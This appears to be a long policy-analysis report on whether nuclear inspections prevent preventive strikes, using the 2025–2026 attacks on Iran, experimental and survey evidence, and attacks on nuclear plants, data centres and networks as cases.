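Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said as the bombing began that Iran had recently taken steps to turn its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within months. The inspectors had reported no such steps, but his claim about Iran's capacity was close to their figures. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated in May that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in probably less than a week, though turning it into a usable weapon would have taken longer.

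With a breakout time that short, how much warning inspection gives depends on what happens after the uranium leaves a declared plant. Under the monthly visits in the earlier example, an attacker that needed two weeks to prepare would get no useful warning of a one-week breakout. It would have to detect the later work on the weapon itself, which Iran could have done at a site unknown to inspectors.

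Reduced access can make a clean report less reassuring, even if inspectors are right that nobody is building a weapon. Under the payoffs in the section on power shifts, an attacker should wait if its rival has less than about a 15% chance of finishing a weapon unnoticed in the coming year. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran had no programme in June 2025 but a 20% chance of starting and completing one within a year, and that inspectors would miss it or report it too late in 80% of cases. The chance of an unnoticed bomb would be 16%, just above the limit. If Iran had still allowed the access it gave in 2016, and inspectors would have warned in time in half of cases, the chance would be 10%.

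Jelnov and colleagues' original model fits Iran less well than it first appears to. The model counts any programme within a year or two of a finished bomb as building one, so Iran was arguably a builder even without a decision to make a weapon. Opening more sites to inspectors would have exposed Iran's capability without removing it. To become safe in the model's sense, Iran would have had to give up most of its enriched uranium, as it did under the 2015 agreement.

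A strong rival explanation is that Israel struck because it had the opportunity. In 2024 it had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran had armed partly to deter an Israeli attack. That made a strike less risky for Israel whether or not Iran was building a bomb. Netanyahu also named Iran's ballistic missiles as a threat, and nuclear inspections could not have removed that threat.

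The American decision to attack looks different. Trump dismissed his own intelligence agencies' judgement and said he thought Iran was very close to a bomb. By the time American aircraft attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, Israel had been bombing for nine days and controlled much of Iran's airspace. Joining the war was less risky than starting one, and only American bombs had a good chance of reaching the plant under the mountain at Fordow. Alliance politics may have mattered as much as any new belief about Iran.

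### What the strikes did to the programme and to inspection

The strikes stopped known enrichment but left the uranium unaccounted for. Iranian officials said that damage at Natanz and Fordow had ended enrichment there, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. But Grossi estimated in late June 2025 that Iran could have some centrifuges producing enriched uranium again within months (Michigan Public, 2025). Asked in May 2026 whether the war that began that February had prevented an Iranian bomb, he answered "yes and no" (Milken Institute, 2026).

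The agency stopped inspections when the bombing started and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. The dates in the table's middle column come from the IAEA report of May 2025, and that column's entry for the new Isfahan plant comes from Weiss. The last column draws on later IAEA findings and news reports of November 2026.

| What inspectors wanted to check | Last check before the strikes | Position in November 2026 |
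|---|---|---|
| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | 27–28 May 2025 | No access since the strikes |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 17 May 2025 | Size and location unknown |
| Workshops that make centrifuge parts | February 2021 | Number of centrifuges unknown |
| Undeclared places, under the Additional Protocol | February 2021 | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never | Exact location unknown |

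The losses in the first two rows are new, while those in the next two date back to 2021. An attacker that worried in 2025 about a hidden workshop had more reason to worry a year later, because the uranium that could supply it was by then also unaccounted for.

Iran at first gave inspectors some access. By February 2026 it had let them into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction at Karun, according to Israel National News. In September 2025 it had signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume at all declared sites. It took no steps to carry out the agreement and declared it over on 20 November, the day the board passed another resolution demanding information.

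In early February 2026 the IAEA saw regular traffic in satellite images of the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels and asked for access. Iran refused. A few days earlier, according to the IAEA, Iran had written that ordinary inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations" while threats continued. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, attended indirect talks between American and Iranian officials in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and hit some nuclear sites.

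This second attack is closer to the models' standard case than the first, because the suspected state had closed its most important sites and the attackers had to rely on their own intelligence. But preventing a bomb was only one of several stated aims of the war, as Grossi's interviewer remarked in the Milken Institute transcript, and letting inspectors into the tunnel at Isfahan could have addressed only that aim. The attack also came two days after a round of talks, which makes it hard to know whether Washington had given up on inspection or never expected much from it.

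### Iran's refusal after the strikes

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June 2026 but to no other site. Iran allowed no inspections in the following three months, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States. The four governments argued that the IAEA board had waited more than a year to report Iran to the Security Council and that waiting had produced no improvement. The board approved the referral in September by 23 votes to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026).

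Iran let inspectors into Bushehr again that month. In November the agency reported that it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, and suggested that Iran restore access in "incremental steps", according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November.

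Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes. He also said that Iran had built underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). If that is true, the threat of attack had made the programme harder to inspect long before the strikes began.

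Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security fits Iran's stated reasons well, because a visit to a bombed plant would show Iran's enemies what had survived and what they needed to hit again. It also fits Iran's decisions about access. Iran admitted inspectors to undamaged sites and later to Bushehr, where they could learn little of military value.

The same pattern would appear if Iran were hiding uranium for a future bomb, because the bombed sites are also where the uranium was. Or Iran may want its enemies to be unsure what it has, as in Baliga and Sjöström's model, or may be withholding access so it can offer it in negotiations. The record up to the end of November 2026 does not distinguish between these explanations, but they call for different responses. Limiting what inspectors may report about a site's condition could help with a fear of renewed attack, but would do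 little to persuade a government that was hiding a programme or wanted its enemies to be unsure.

### Strikes that never happened

These cases cannot show how often inspection prevents attacks, because there are very few of them and they are not independent. Iraq and Syria each appear twice, and the potential attacker is always Israel, the United States or both. Other governments, such as those of China or India, may behave differently.

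The sample also leaves out most of the cases in which inspection may have prevented a strike. Strikes are easy to identify, but a government that decides against one after reading an inspection report may leave no public record of the decision. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and historians could study their deliberations only when the archives opened decades later. Counting the dozens of states that accept safeguards and never face a threat of attack as successes would exaggerate the effect of inspection, because most of them have no enemy that would consider attacking.

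Inspectors look hardest at the states that other governments already suspect, and those states are also the most likely to be attacked. A simple comparison of inspected and uninspected states could therefore make inspection look dangerous even if it prevented some attacks.

Attackers' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A government that wants to weaken or overthrow a rival has good reason to cite nuclear weapons, because other governments more readily accept that danger as grounds for war. It may also sincerely believe the danger exists. American leaders in 2003 probably did think that Iraq had chemical weapons, and many of them also wanted Saddam gone. Both were reasons to invade, so we cannot tell from the invasion whether a more convincing inspection report would have stopped them.

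## Statistical studies and experiments on striking first

Well-known cases are too few to compare statistically, but researchers can enlarge the sample by adding attacks that governments considered but did not carry out. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) did this for 1941 to 2000 in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had a history of violent conflict or divergent foreign policy interests, or if the suspected state was highly autocratic.

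Their estimate for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. In a logit model, the usual tool for yes-or-no outcomes, this means that one more unit of past conflict multiplies the odds of an attack by about 17. The 95% confidence interval for that multiplier runs from about 2 to 120. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but the events are too rare to estimate its size precisely. Fox and colleagues reproduced the estimate in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence.

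Considering an attack and carrying one out may have different causes. Summarizing their earlier work in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) wrote that states are much more likely to consider attacking autocracies than democracies, but that an actual attack typically requires a history of violence between the two states. Most attacks took place during ongoing wars, and up to 2012 they counted only two in peacetime, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

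They therefore judged an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage suggested. Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war, and Iran's plants were too dispersed, and perhaps too well hidden, for strikes to achieve much. Israel attacked in June 2025, after the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. That sequence is consistent with the finding about past violence, but the attack counts against the expectation that dispersed plants would discourage one.

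The number of attacks depends heavily on the definition. Horschig (2024), in *Reinforcing the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, includes assassinations, sabotage and cyberattacks, and counts 70 attacks since 1942. Assassinations are the most common kind, followed by air strikes. Seven of the 70 took place in the two years after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, compared with an average of about 1.6 per two years before then. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting of covert operations. The increase also depends on what counts as an attack on a weapons programme, since the seven include cyberattacks on American national laboratories.

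The war of February 2026 raises the same problem. According to CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran’s Nuclear Program*, the June 2025 strikes were limited to key nuclear targets, while the February strikes hit a wide range of targets. A dataset could record the February war as either an attack on a nuclear programme or a general war that included such an attack.

### Inspection is missing from the statistics

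None of the three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify measures inspection. Later work covers other subjects. *Turning a Blind Eye* (Horschig, 2024) examines how other governments respond to an attack, which depends largely on whether the target stays silent. *Replication Data for: Unfair fights* accompanies a study of unequal power that finds preventive conflict is more likely when the two states start out further apart in strength.

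The cases that Fuhrmann lists allow a crude comparison. Leaving aside the Second World War, attackers bombed nuclear sites in three states without nuclear weapons: Iraq, Iran and Syria. All three had accepted comprehensive IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Fuhrmann also names six states that a rival considered attacking before they had nuclear weapons and then spared: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. Of these, only North Korea had accepted comprehensive safeguards by the time a rival considered attacking it.

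The two groups differ in many ways besides inspection, so this comparison does not show that inspection is dangerous. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's sites during a long war, and several of the spared states could have retaliated severely. Sometimes the two sides were fighting about inspection itself. In January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors, who were there only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War.

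A better study would record, for each pair of states in each year, where inspectors could go, what they reported and how likely the potential attacker thought a weapons programme was. It could then follow the same pair as access changed. The results might still mislead, because access often changes along with political relations, as it did with Iran in 2015. To isolate the effect of inspection, researchers would need a change in access unrelated to how hostile the two states were.

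### Attacks out of fear in the laboratory

Experimenters can control what players know and what they stand to lose. *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) uses a game in which players can gain only protection by attacking. According to Hey Sigmund's *What Lies Beneath*, a summary for general readers, both players get 1,500 points if neither presses a red button. A player who presses it first loses 100 points, makes the opponent lose 1,000 and disables the opponent's button.

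The table gives one player's points, assuming that if both try to strike, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent tries to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Player waits | 1,500 | 500 |
| Player tries to strike | 1,400 | 950 |

Simunovic and colleagues found that the mere possibility of an attack led a significant proportion of participants to strike first. According to Hey Sigmund, most participants who believed their opponent could attack struck first.

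Like the game between two armed states in the section on surprise attack, this game has an equilibrium in which both players wait and another in which both strike. Waiting is better only if the chance that the opponent strikes is below 100/550, or about 18%, though *The Preemptive Strike Game*, Simunovic's thesis on the design, describes remaining passive as clearly the better choice. If half of all opponents strike, waiting earns 1,000 points on average and striking earns 1,175, so a player in such a group who fears a strike has judged the others correctly.

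Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition for peace also fails here. Attacking instead of waiting loses a player 100 points if the opponent is peaceful but gains 450 if the opponent attacks, so slight doubts about the other side could be enough to make both strike. The experiment therefore shows that people act on this fear when waiting could lose them many more points than attacking, but not that they would do so in every game where peace is best for both.

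Players might also strike out of spite. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), an experiment with 176 participants that separated fear from spite, reports that fear led to attacks and spite did not. It also reports that people attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. A player who knows that the opponent's button does not work is in much the same position as a state whose inspectors have proved its rival harmless. If spite is rare, such proof should prevent most of these attacks. Imperfect evidence, such as a test of the button that sometimes gives the wrong answer, might prevent far fewer.

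The game lasts for one encounter, whereas the first-strike game in Abbink and de Haan's *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (2014) runs over many rounds. Two players accumulate earnings, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other, who then loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and cannot strike back. If both players cared only about money and were sure of each other, neither would need to strike. Abbink and de Haan ran four treatments to separate spite, fear of spite and trust. They found no pure nastiness but a strong fear of it, and mutual trust reduced hostility considerably.

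So people feared a motive their opponents did not have. Only information about the opponent's intentions could correct that mistake. An inspector who counted weapons would find that the opponent could strike, which both players already know.

### Hidden weapons and shifting power

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, added an arms race to the first-strike game. Players could spend their earnings on weapons, and only the better-armed player could strike. Deterrence was stronger when players could not see each other's weapons. This result is some of the most direct experimental support for Baliga and Sjöström's argument that doubt can protect a weak state, although their model also lets the weak state choose whether to admit inspectors. In the experiment, the researchers decided whether weapons were visible, so players could not draw conclusions from a refusal.

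Fear of a rival's future strength also leads to attacks in laboratory experiments. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), a rising power makes an offer to a declining one, which accepts it or fights. The odds of winning then shift towards the rising power, and the two bargain again. Participants fought fewer wars when the shift was smaller and when the rising power could commit to a later offer, as Powell's theory of commitment problems predicts.

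Communication also reduced the number of wars, which is harder to explain with a model in which unenforced promises are worthless. Some players presumably kept their word, or expected others to, but governments may not trust an unenforced promise from a rising rival. There were also fewer wars when players interacted repeatedly, and those results may be a better guide to relations between states, which rarely deal with each other only once.

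### Do people inspect and violate as the theory predicts?

The inspection game makes the odd prediction that a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not violations. Rauhut (2009) tested this in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, using a laboratory experiment on crime rather than arms control.

In laboratory experiments testing the same prediction, heavier punishment did reduce inspection, but it also reduced violations. People responded directly to their own penalty and did not fully allow for how the other side would adjust. Such experiments compare average rates across groups, so they don't show whether any individual chooses at random.

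In Jelnov and colleagues' model, punishing mistaken strikes more heavily does not make an attacker with no intelligence about its opponent strike less often. But if attackers react to their own losses as the laboratory subjects did, heavier punishment would reduce attacks. The size of that reduction is unknown, since the subjects were deciding about small sums of money, not war.

Real violators may know the penalty but not the chance of detection. Hippel and Langenbach designed a preregistered experiment around this difference, noting that authorities announce penalties publicly while the intensity of monitoring is harder to observe. Similarly, a state considering a secret weapons programme can guess the consequences of exposure, but not how closely foreign intelligence agencies are watching.

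Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues had pairs repeatedly play an inspection game in which an employee works or shirks and an employer decides whether to check. When employers could punish or reward only after an inspection, punishments and rewards reduced shirking equally, and both increased the pair's joint earnings. When employers could punish or reward without inspecting first, rewards worked better.

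That result gives some support to agreements that reward a state for complying under inspection, such as the North Korean deal of 1994. The comparison is loose, though, because an employer and an employee both benefit from honest work, while a state that gives up a weapons programme may lose something it values highly. An employer also has no option as drastic as an air strike.

### Surveys about preventive strikes

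*Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports the best-known survey experiment on preventive force. Tomz and Weeks asked 762 British and 1,273 American adults about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. Some respondents read that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. Support for a strike was lower among those who read that it was a democracy, by about 13 percentage points in Britain and 11 in the United States.

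Respondents were randomly assigned a version, so the difference in support must come from the description of the regime. Tomz and Weeks traced it mainly to perceived threat and moral objections, not to expectations about the cost of a strike or its chance of success. In terms of the strike threshold, people saw less to gain from destroying a democracy's bomb. The scenario presented the programme as a fact, so the difference could not come from the probability that the country was building a bomb, which is mainly what inspection changes.

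Other experiments also vary the stakes while keeping the danger certain or leaving it vague. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a study of nearly 3,000 Americans, found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. People appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. Horschig (2021) found that reminding people in Israel and the United States of their own death made them more likely to support extreme measures such as a nuclear first strike. If fear moves opinion this much, reassuring evidence from inspectors may influence it less than a calculation of probabilities would suggest.

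Polls about real crises are less controlled than experiments. *What do Americans really think about conflict with nuclear North Korea?* (2019) points out that a 2017 Gallup question about "military action" did not specify its goals, its scale or whether it would involve nuclear weapons. In a June 2025 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 27% of Americans supported using bunker-busting bombs against Iran's nuclear programme and 35% opposed it. Support was 25% among people who answered before the government announced the American strike and 32% among those who answered afterwards. The announcement may have changed minds, but the two groups may also have included different kinds of people.

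Public opinion matters here only if it affects the people who decide. Smetana tested this with British members of parliament and with British and American officials by varying how much public support a nuclear strike was said to have. The participants' own views responded to the level of support. But they were judging imaginary scenarios, without classified intelligence, advisers or responsibility for the outcome.

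### An experiment that would test inspection

No published experiment appears to combine inspection, private information and the option to attack. Researchers could base one on Jelnov and colleagues' model. The payoffs below differ from those in their example, where suspects want a bomb so badly that attackers strike most of the time in any case.

One participant plays a suspect and the other an attacker. The suspect secretly chooses whether to build a weapon, and can open its sites if it has not built one. It gets 100 points if it builds a weapon that survives, 60 if it has no weapon and is not struck, 20 if it is struck without having one, and nothing if a strike destroys its weapon. Half of the suspects lose 10 points if they open their sites and the other half lose 50, and only the suspect knows which applies to it. The attacker gets 100 points if there is neither a weapon nor a strike,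 70 if it destroys a weapon, 20 if it strikes a suspect that has no weapon, and nothing if it does not strike a suspect that has one.

Researchers would then vary whether suspects can open their sites and whether the attacker gets a signal that is correct 80% of the time. With these payoffs, the model predicts the following.

| Attacker's signal | Can suspects open? | Suspects that open | Closed suspects that build | Closed suspects struck | All suspects struck |
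|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0% | 53% | 67% | 67% |
| None | Yes | 50% | 53% | 67% | 33% |
| 80% correct | No | 0% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| 80% correct | Yes | 0% | 22% | 19% | 19% |

The first two rows test whether inspection protects only the suspects that accept it. The model predicts that attackers will strike suspects with closed sites equally often in both rows. If attackers treat refusal as an admission of guilt, they would strike these suspects more often in the second row, which would mean that inspection puts them in greater danger. The last two rows test whether good intelligence makes suspects stop opening their sites.

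Before choosing whether to strike, attackers should also estimate the chance that a suspect that refused inspection has built a weapon. With these payoffs, striking is worthwhile only if that chance is above 53%. An attacker who strikes after estimating 30% has some motive other than points, such as a wish to punish the refusal, while one who strikes after estimating 80% may have misjudged how suspects behave.

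The experiment would need many participants. Suppose each person makes one decision and refusals raise the rate of strikes on closed suspects from 67% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would need about 315 decisions on closed suspects in each of the first two rows. Half of the suspects in the second row should open their sites, so that row alone would need about 630 pairs. Repeated rounds would require fewer people, but decisions by the same person are not independent, and players need some practice before their choices can settle near an equilibrium.

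A survey could test the attacker's side of the problem with less effort. Respondents, ideally including officials, would read about the same suspected programme with one of three inspection results: a clean report after full access, a clean report after limited access, or a refusal. The survey would separately vary how confident intelligence agencies were said to be that the programme existed. Respondents would then estimate the probability that it existed and say whether they supported attacking. Their answers would show whether inspectors' reports change what people believe, and whether people who change their beliefs also stop supporting a strike.

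## Attacks on power, nuclear and computing infrastructure

Whether inspection can protect a grid, a nuclear plant or a data centre depends on why someone would attack it. In most of the models so far, the attacker would leave its rival alone if it were sure that there was no weapon. But an air force that bombs a power station in wartime does not suspect it of hiding a weapon, so it would learn nothing new if inspectors certified that the site was only a power station.

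### Three motives

A state may attack a facility to stop a capability it fears, as Israel did at Osirak. It may also attack to weaken an enemy in a war by cutting off electricity, fuel or computing, or to coerce the enemy or its allies by causing damage until they give in. Proof that the other state is not developing the feared capability can remove only the first motive.

Let *M* be what the attacker gains from the damage itself, whether or not its rival is building a weapon. Attacking then pays when *pG* + *M* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which puts the strike threshold at

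(*K* − *M*)/(*K* + *G*).

With *K* at 0.8 and *G* at 0.7, as in the first section, the threshold is 0.53 when *M* is zero and 0.33 when *M* is 0.3. If *M* exceeds 0.8, the attacker strikes even if it is certain there is no weapon.

States often attack infrastructure for more than one reason. In 1999 NATO cut off much of Serbia's electricity. It argued that Serbian forces depended on the supply, but its spokesman also said that Serbs could have power and water again if their president accepted NATO's terms.

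Proof that a site is purely civilian may still raise *K*, because attacking it would do more damage to the attacker's standing. But a state trying to coerce another may choose a civilian site because so many people depend on it. If the attacker would stop once its demand was met, inspectors could help more by verifying the concession, for example by confirming that troops have left a disputed area.

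### A promise without inspectors: India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan agreed on 31 December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations or encourage anyone else to. The agreement covers reactors, fuel factories, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. Each January the two governments exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of every site, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. The exchange on 1 January 2026 was the 35th in a row, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). The two countries exchanged lists that day even though they had fought each other in May 2025.

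This promise applies whether or not a facility is peaceful, so an enrichment plant that could make bomb material has the same protection as a power reactor, and neither side has to reveal what it does there. The agreement has no inspectors and no compliance measures. NTI adds that each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete.

Coe and Vaynman argue that transparency can help an attacker. Giving a rival the coordinates of a large reactor adds little to this risk, because satellites can already find it. Listing a secret plant would reveal much more, so any sites missing from a list are likely to be those whose disclosure would matter most.

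Both states probably keep the promise because they fear retaliation. Suppose a state gains 1 by destroying the other side's plant and loses 5 if one of its own is destroyed. It does better by holding back if it expects retaliation with a probability above 0.2. No attack on a listed site has come to light, but the two countries might have shown the same restraint without an agreement, because both have nuclear weapons and fallout could drift back over the border. The yearly exchange at least confirms that both governments still accept the rule, and it prevents either from claiming that it hit a listed site by mistake.

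India has proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has always refused. NTI doubts that India would now want this, because India's draft nuclear doctrine relied on threatening unacceptable damage, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to spare such targets.

### Observers on the front line at Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces have held the Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine, Europe's largest nuclear power station, since March 2022. IAEA staff have worked there since 1 September 2022 because of concerns about nuclear safety, not a hidden weapon. The reactors no longer generate electricity, but they still need it for cooling. On 25 November 2026, the plant lost its only remaining external power line and had to rely on diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to Anews' *IAEA seeks 9th local ceasefire at Ukraines Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*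 (2026).

The clearest benefit of the IAEA's involvement at the Zaporizhzhia plant is a series of local ceasefires that let crews repair power lines. The sixth, in June 2026, allowed them to repair the plant's main line, although engineers later found more damage. In November the agency was trying to arrange a ninth. Staff at the site can also check what has happened. The day after drones hit a fire station that backs up the plant's own brigade, an IAEA team visited and confirmed serious damage to the building and several fire engines, as Xinhua's *Drone attacks damage fire station backing Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, says IAEA chief* (2026) reports.

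The observers' presence has not stopped the attacks. Kyiv Independent's *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, IAEA says* lists an August explosion at a bus stop used by staff, which killed one person and injured 15, and drone attacks in early October on transformers at the neighbouring thermal power station. Drones then killed one plant worker on 29 October and another in November. The observers may still have prevented some attacks, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them. But the ceasefires mostly helped to repair damage after attacks rather than prevent them.

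The IAEA did not say which side had carried out the attack in November, and Moscow and Kyiv regularly blame each other. Because they are the only two suspects, clearing one would amount to accusing the other. The agency needs both governments' cooperation to keep its staff on site and arrange repairs, which may be why it avoids assigning blame. But a state that escapes blame for an attack has less reason to fear retaliation.

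### The strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a drone had landed near the third, in Bahrain, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting.

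Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company. AWS divides its Emirati sites into three zones so that one can fail without the others, but two went offline. If each zone had a 1% chance of failing on a given day for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing at least two would be about 0.03%. That calculation doesn't apply to an attack, because an enemy can choose to hit two zones at once.

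Reports differ on the wider harm. AP described the disruption as localised and limited. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* blamed the outages for a two-day closure of the Emirati stock market, though the market may have closed for other reasons related to the attacks. The Amazon sites in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reported that some customers had lost data permanently.

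Amazon did not say whose drones they were. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), did not establish whether Iran had aimed at the sites. Iran's Revolutionary Guards then said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it ran work for the US military. AWS declined to comment. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), the Guards claimed in July that they had attacked again, this time firing cruise missiles at what they called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain.

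| Date | Target | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two data centres in the UAE | Direct drone hits | AWS |
| 1 March | One data centre in Bahrain | Damage from a drone strike nearby | AWS |
| 1 March | The same site in Bahrain | Deliberate attack because of US military work | Revolutionary Guards |
| July | Amazon's main hub in Bahrain | Destruction by cruise missiles | Revolutionary Guards |

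The Guards in effect claimed that they were weakening an enemy in war. That explanation fits the Bahrain site, but AWS reported that the direct hits in March were in the Emirates. Iran may also have wanted to punish Gulf governments for their ties to Washington, which would be coercion, or it may have chosen its justification after the attacks. None of these explanations involves Iran fearing a secret weapon inside the buildings. A certificate that the Bahrain site did no military work would have addressed Iran's stated reason for attacking it, but perhaps not its real one.

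Spare capacity elsewhere offers some protection against either motive. AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions. Customers who already had copies abroad had less to lose, so an enemy would gain less by attacking their data centre.

### What an inspector could certify

A data centre that runs an army's logistics looks the same from outside as one that runs a bank's payments. Satellite images can show its size, power supply and cooling equipment, but not whose work it is doing. Armies use computers for communications, supply, intelligence and targeting, and NDTV notes that private companies run most of the data centres involved. One machine may serve several customers at once, while encryption hides what each is doing. Even from inside, much military work looks ordinary, such as paying soldiers or ordering spare parts.

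Inspectors with full access could count the machines, read the contracts, look for links to military networks and check whether military customers had a separate area. They would find it much harder to certify that a shared site did no military work. Suppose 2% of its machines did such work and inspectors examined 50 at random. They would have a 64% chance of picking at least one of those machines, and would still have to recognise what it was doing. An operator can also move computing work between sites over a network, which is impossible with a reactor, so a clean result could go out of date within hours.

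An honest inspector might well find some military use. Under the laws of war, a civilian building that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target, so a finding of even minor use could give an attacker a justification. The treaty rule that NTI quotes forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, dams and dykes, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. Data centres do not have this protection, so an operator with even a few military customers has a reason to refuse inspection.

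Operators could instead keep military work in separate buildings. Inspectors could then certify the remaining sites more easily, and an enemy that wanted only to weaken the armed forces would have less reason to hit those sites. But the military buildings would become more obvious targets, and separation would not deter an enemy that wanted to hurt civilians. Kahn (2026) reports that analysts see the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war in which AI has a growing strategic role. If so, enemies will have more reason to look for the military buildings.

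### Hidden access to computer networks

States can also disrupt a power grid or data centre by breaking into its computers. An intruder with hidden access can copy files or, in some systems, make equipment fail. A government that discovers such access in its grid often cannot tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack. If it fears an imminent attack, it faces the same problem as two armed states that each worry about being struck first.

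Inspecting the suspected intruder would rarely help. The tools used to break into networks are files, which officials can copy, delete or store on a computer in another country. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that its rival has access to its networks, and inspectors of the rival's facilities would detect that access one time in twenty. A clean report would lower the government's estimate only to 59%. The victim's networks are a better place to look, but evidence found there may not show who the intruder was.

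In 1998, American forces were preparing to support UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, by force if necessary, when the Defense Department discovered intrusions into its computer networks. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that investigators first blamed Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Iran made a different mistake when Stuxnet, a computer program, damaged centrifuges at Natanz for more than a year. Iran blamed the failures on bad parts, incompetence or local sabotage, and did not realise it was under cyberattack.

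### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Fear of retaliation might remove the motive to attack even if inspection cannot, but the victim has to know whom to punish. Baliga and colleagues analyse a game in which one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack took place and who was responsible, then decides whether to retaliate. It benefits from retaliating against the actual attacker but loses if it punishes an innocent party. An attacker strikes if the benefit outweighs the extra risk of retaliation.

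If one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too, because the defender has more reason to suspect the aggressive one whenever it detects an attack. The others are then less likely to be punished. A state can exploit this. According to American officials, Russian military hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion onto North Korea.

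The paper gives an example with a single possible attacker in which better attribution, meaning a better ability to identify the attacker, increases attacks. The attacker's benefit from an attack is a third of what it would lose from retaliation, and the defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure it was attacked. An alarm follows three-quarters of attacks, but it also sounds a quarter of the time when there has been no attack. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes with probability 0.25 and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of alarms.

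If the defender learns to recognise code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of all attacks, an alarm without that code becomes more likely to be false. At the old rate of attack, 1,000 opportunities would produce 125 real attacks with an alarm but no code, and 188 false alarms. An alarm without the code would be only 40% likely to be real, so the defender would not retaliate. The attacker would then be certain of punishment in only a quarter of its attacks, which is not enough to deter it. It would attack more often until alarms without the code were again likely enough to be real to justify retaliation.

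The table gives the new equilibrium, along with two other improvements worked out from the same equations. "Ambiguous alarm" means one without the code.

| Defender's evidence | Attack | Retaliation after an ambiguous alarm | Retaliation when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 67% | 12.5% |
| Code found in a quarter of attacks | 33% | 33% | 5.6% |
| Code found in 40% of attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
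| No code, but half as many false alarms | 14% | 53% | 5.7% |

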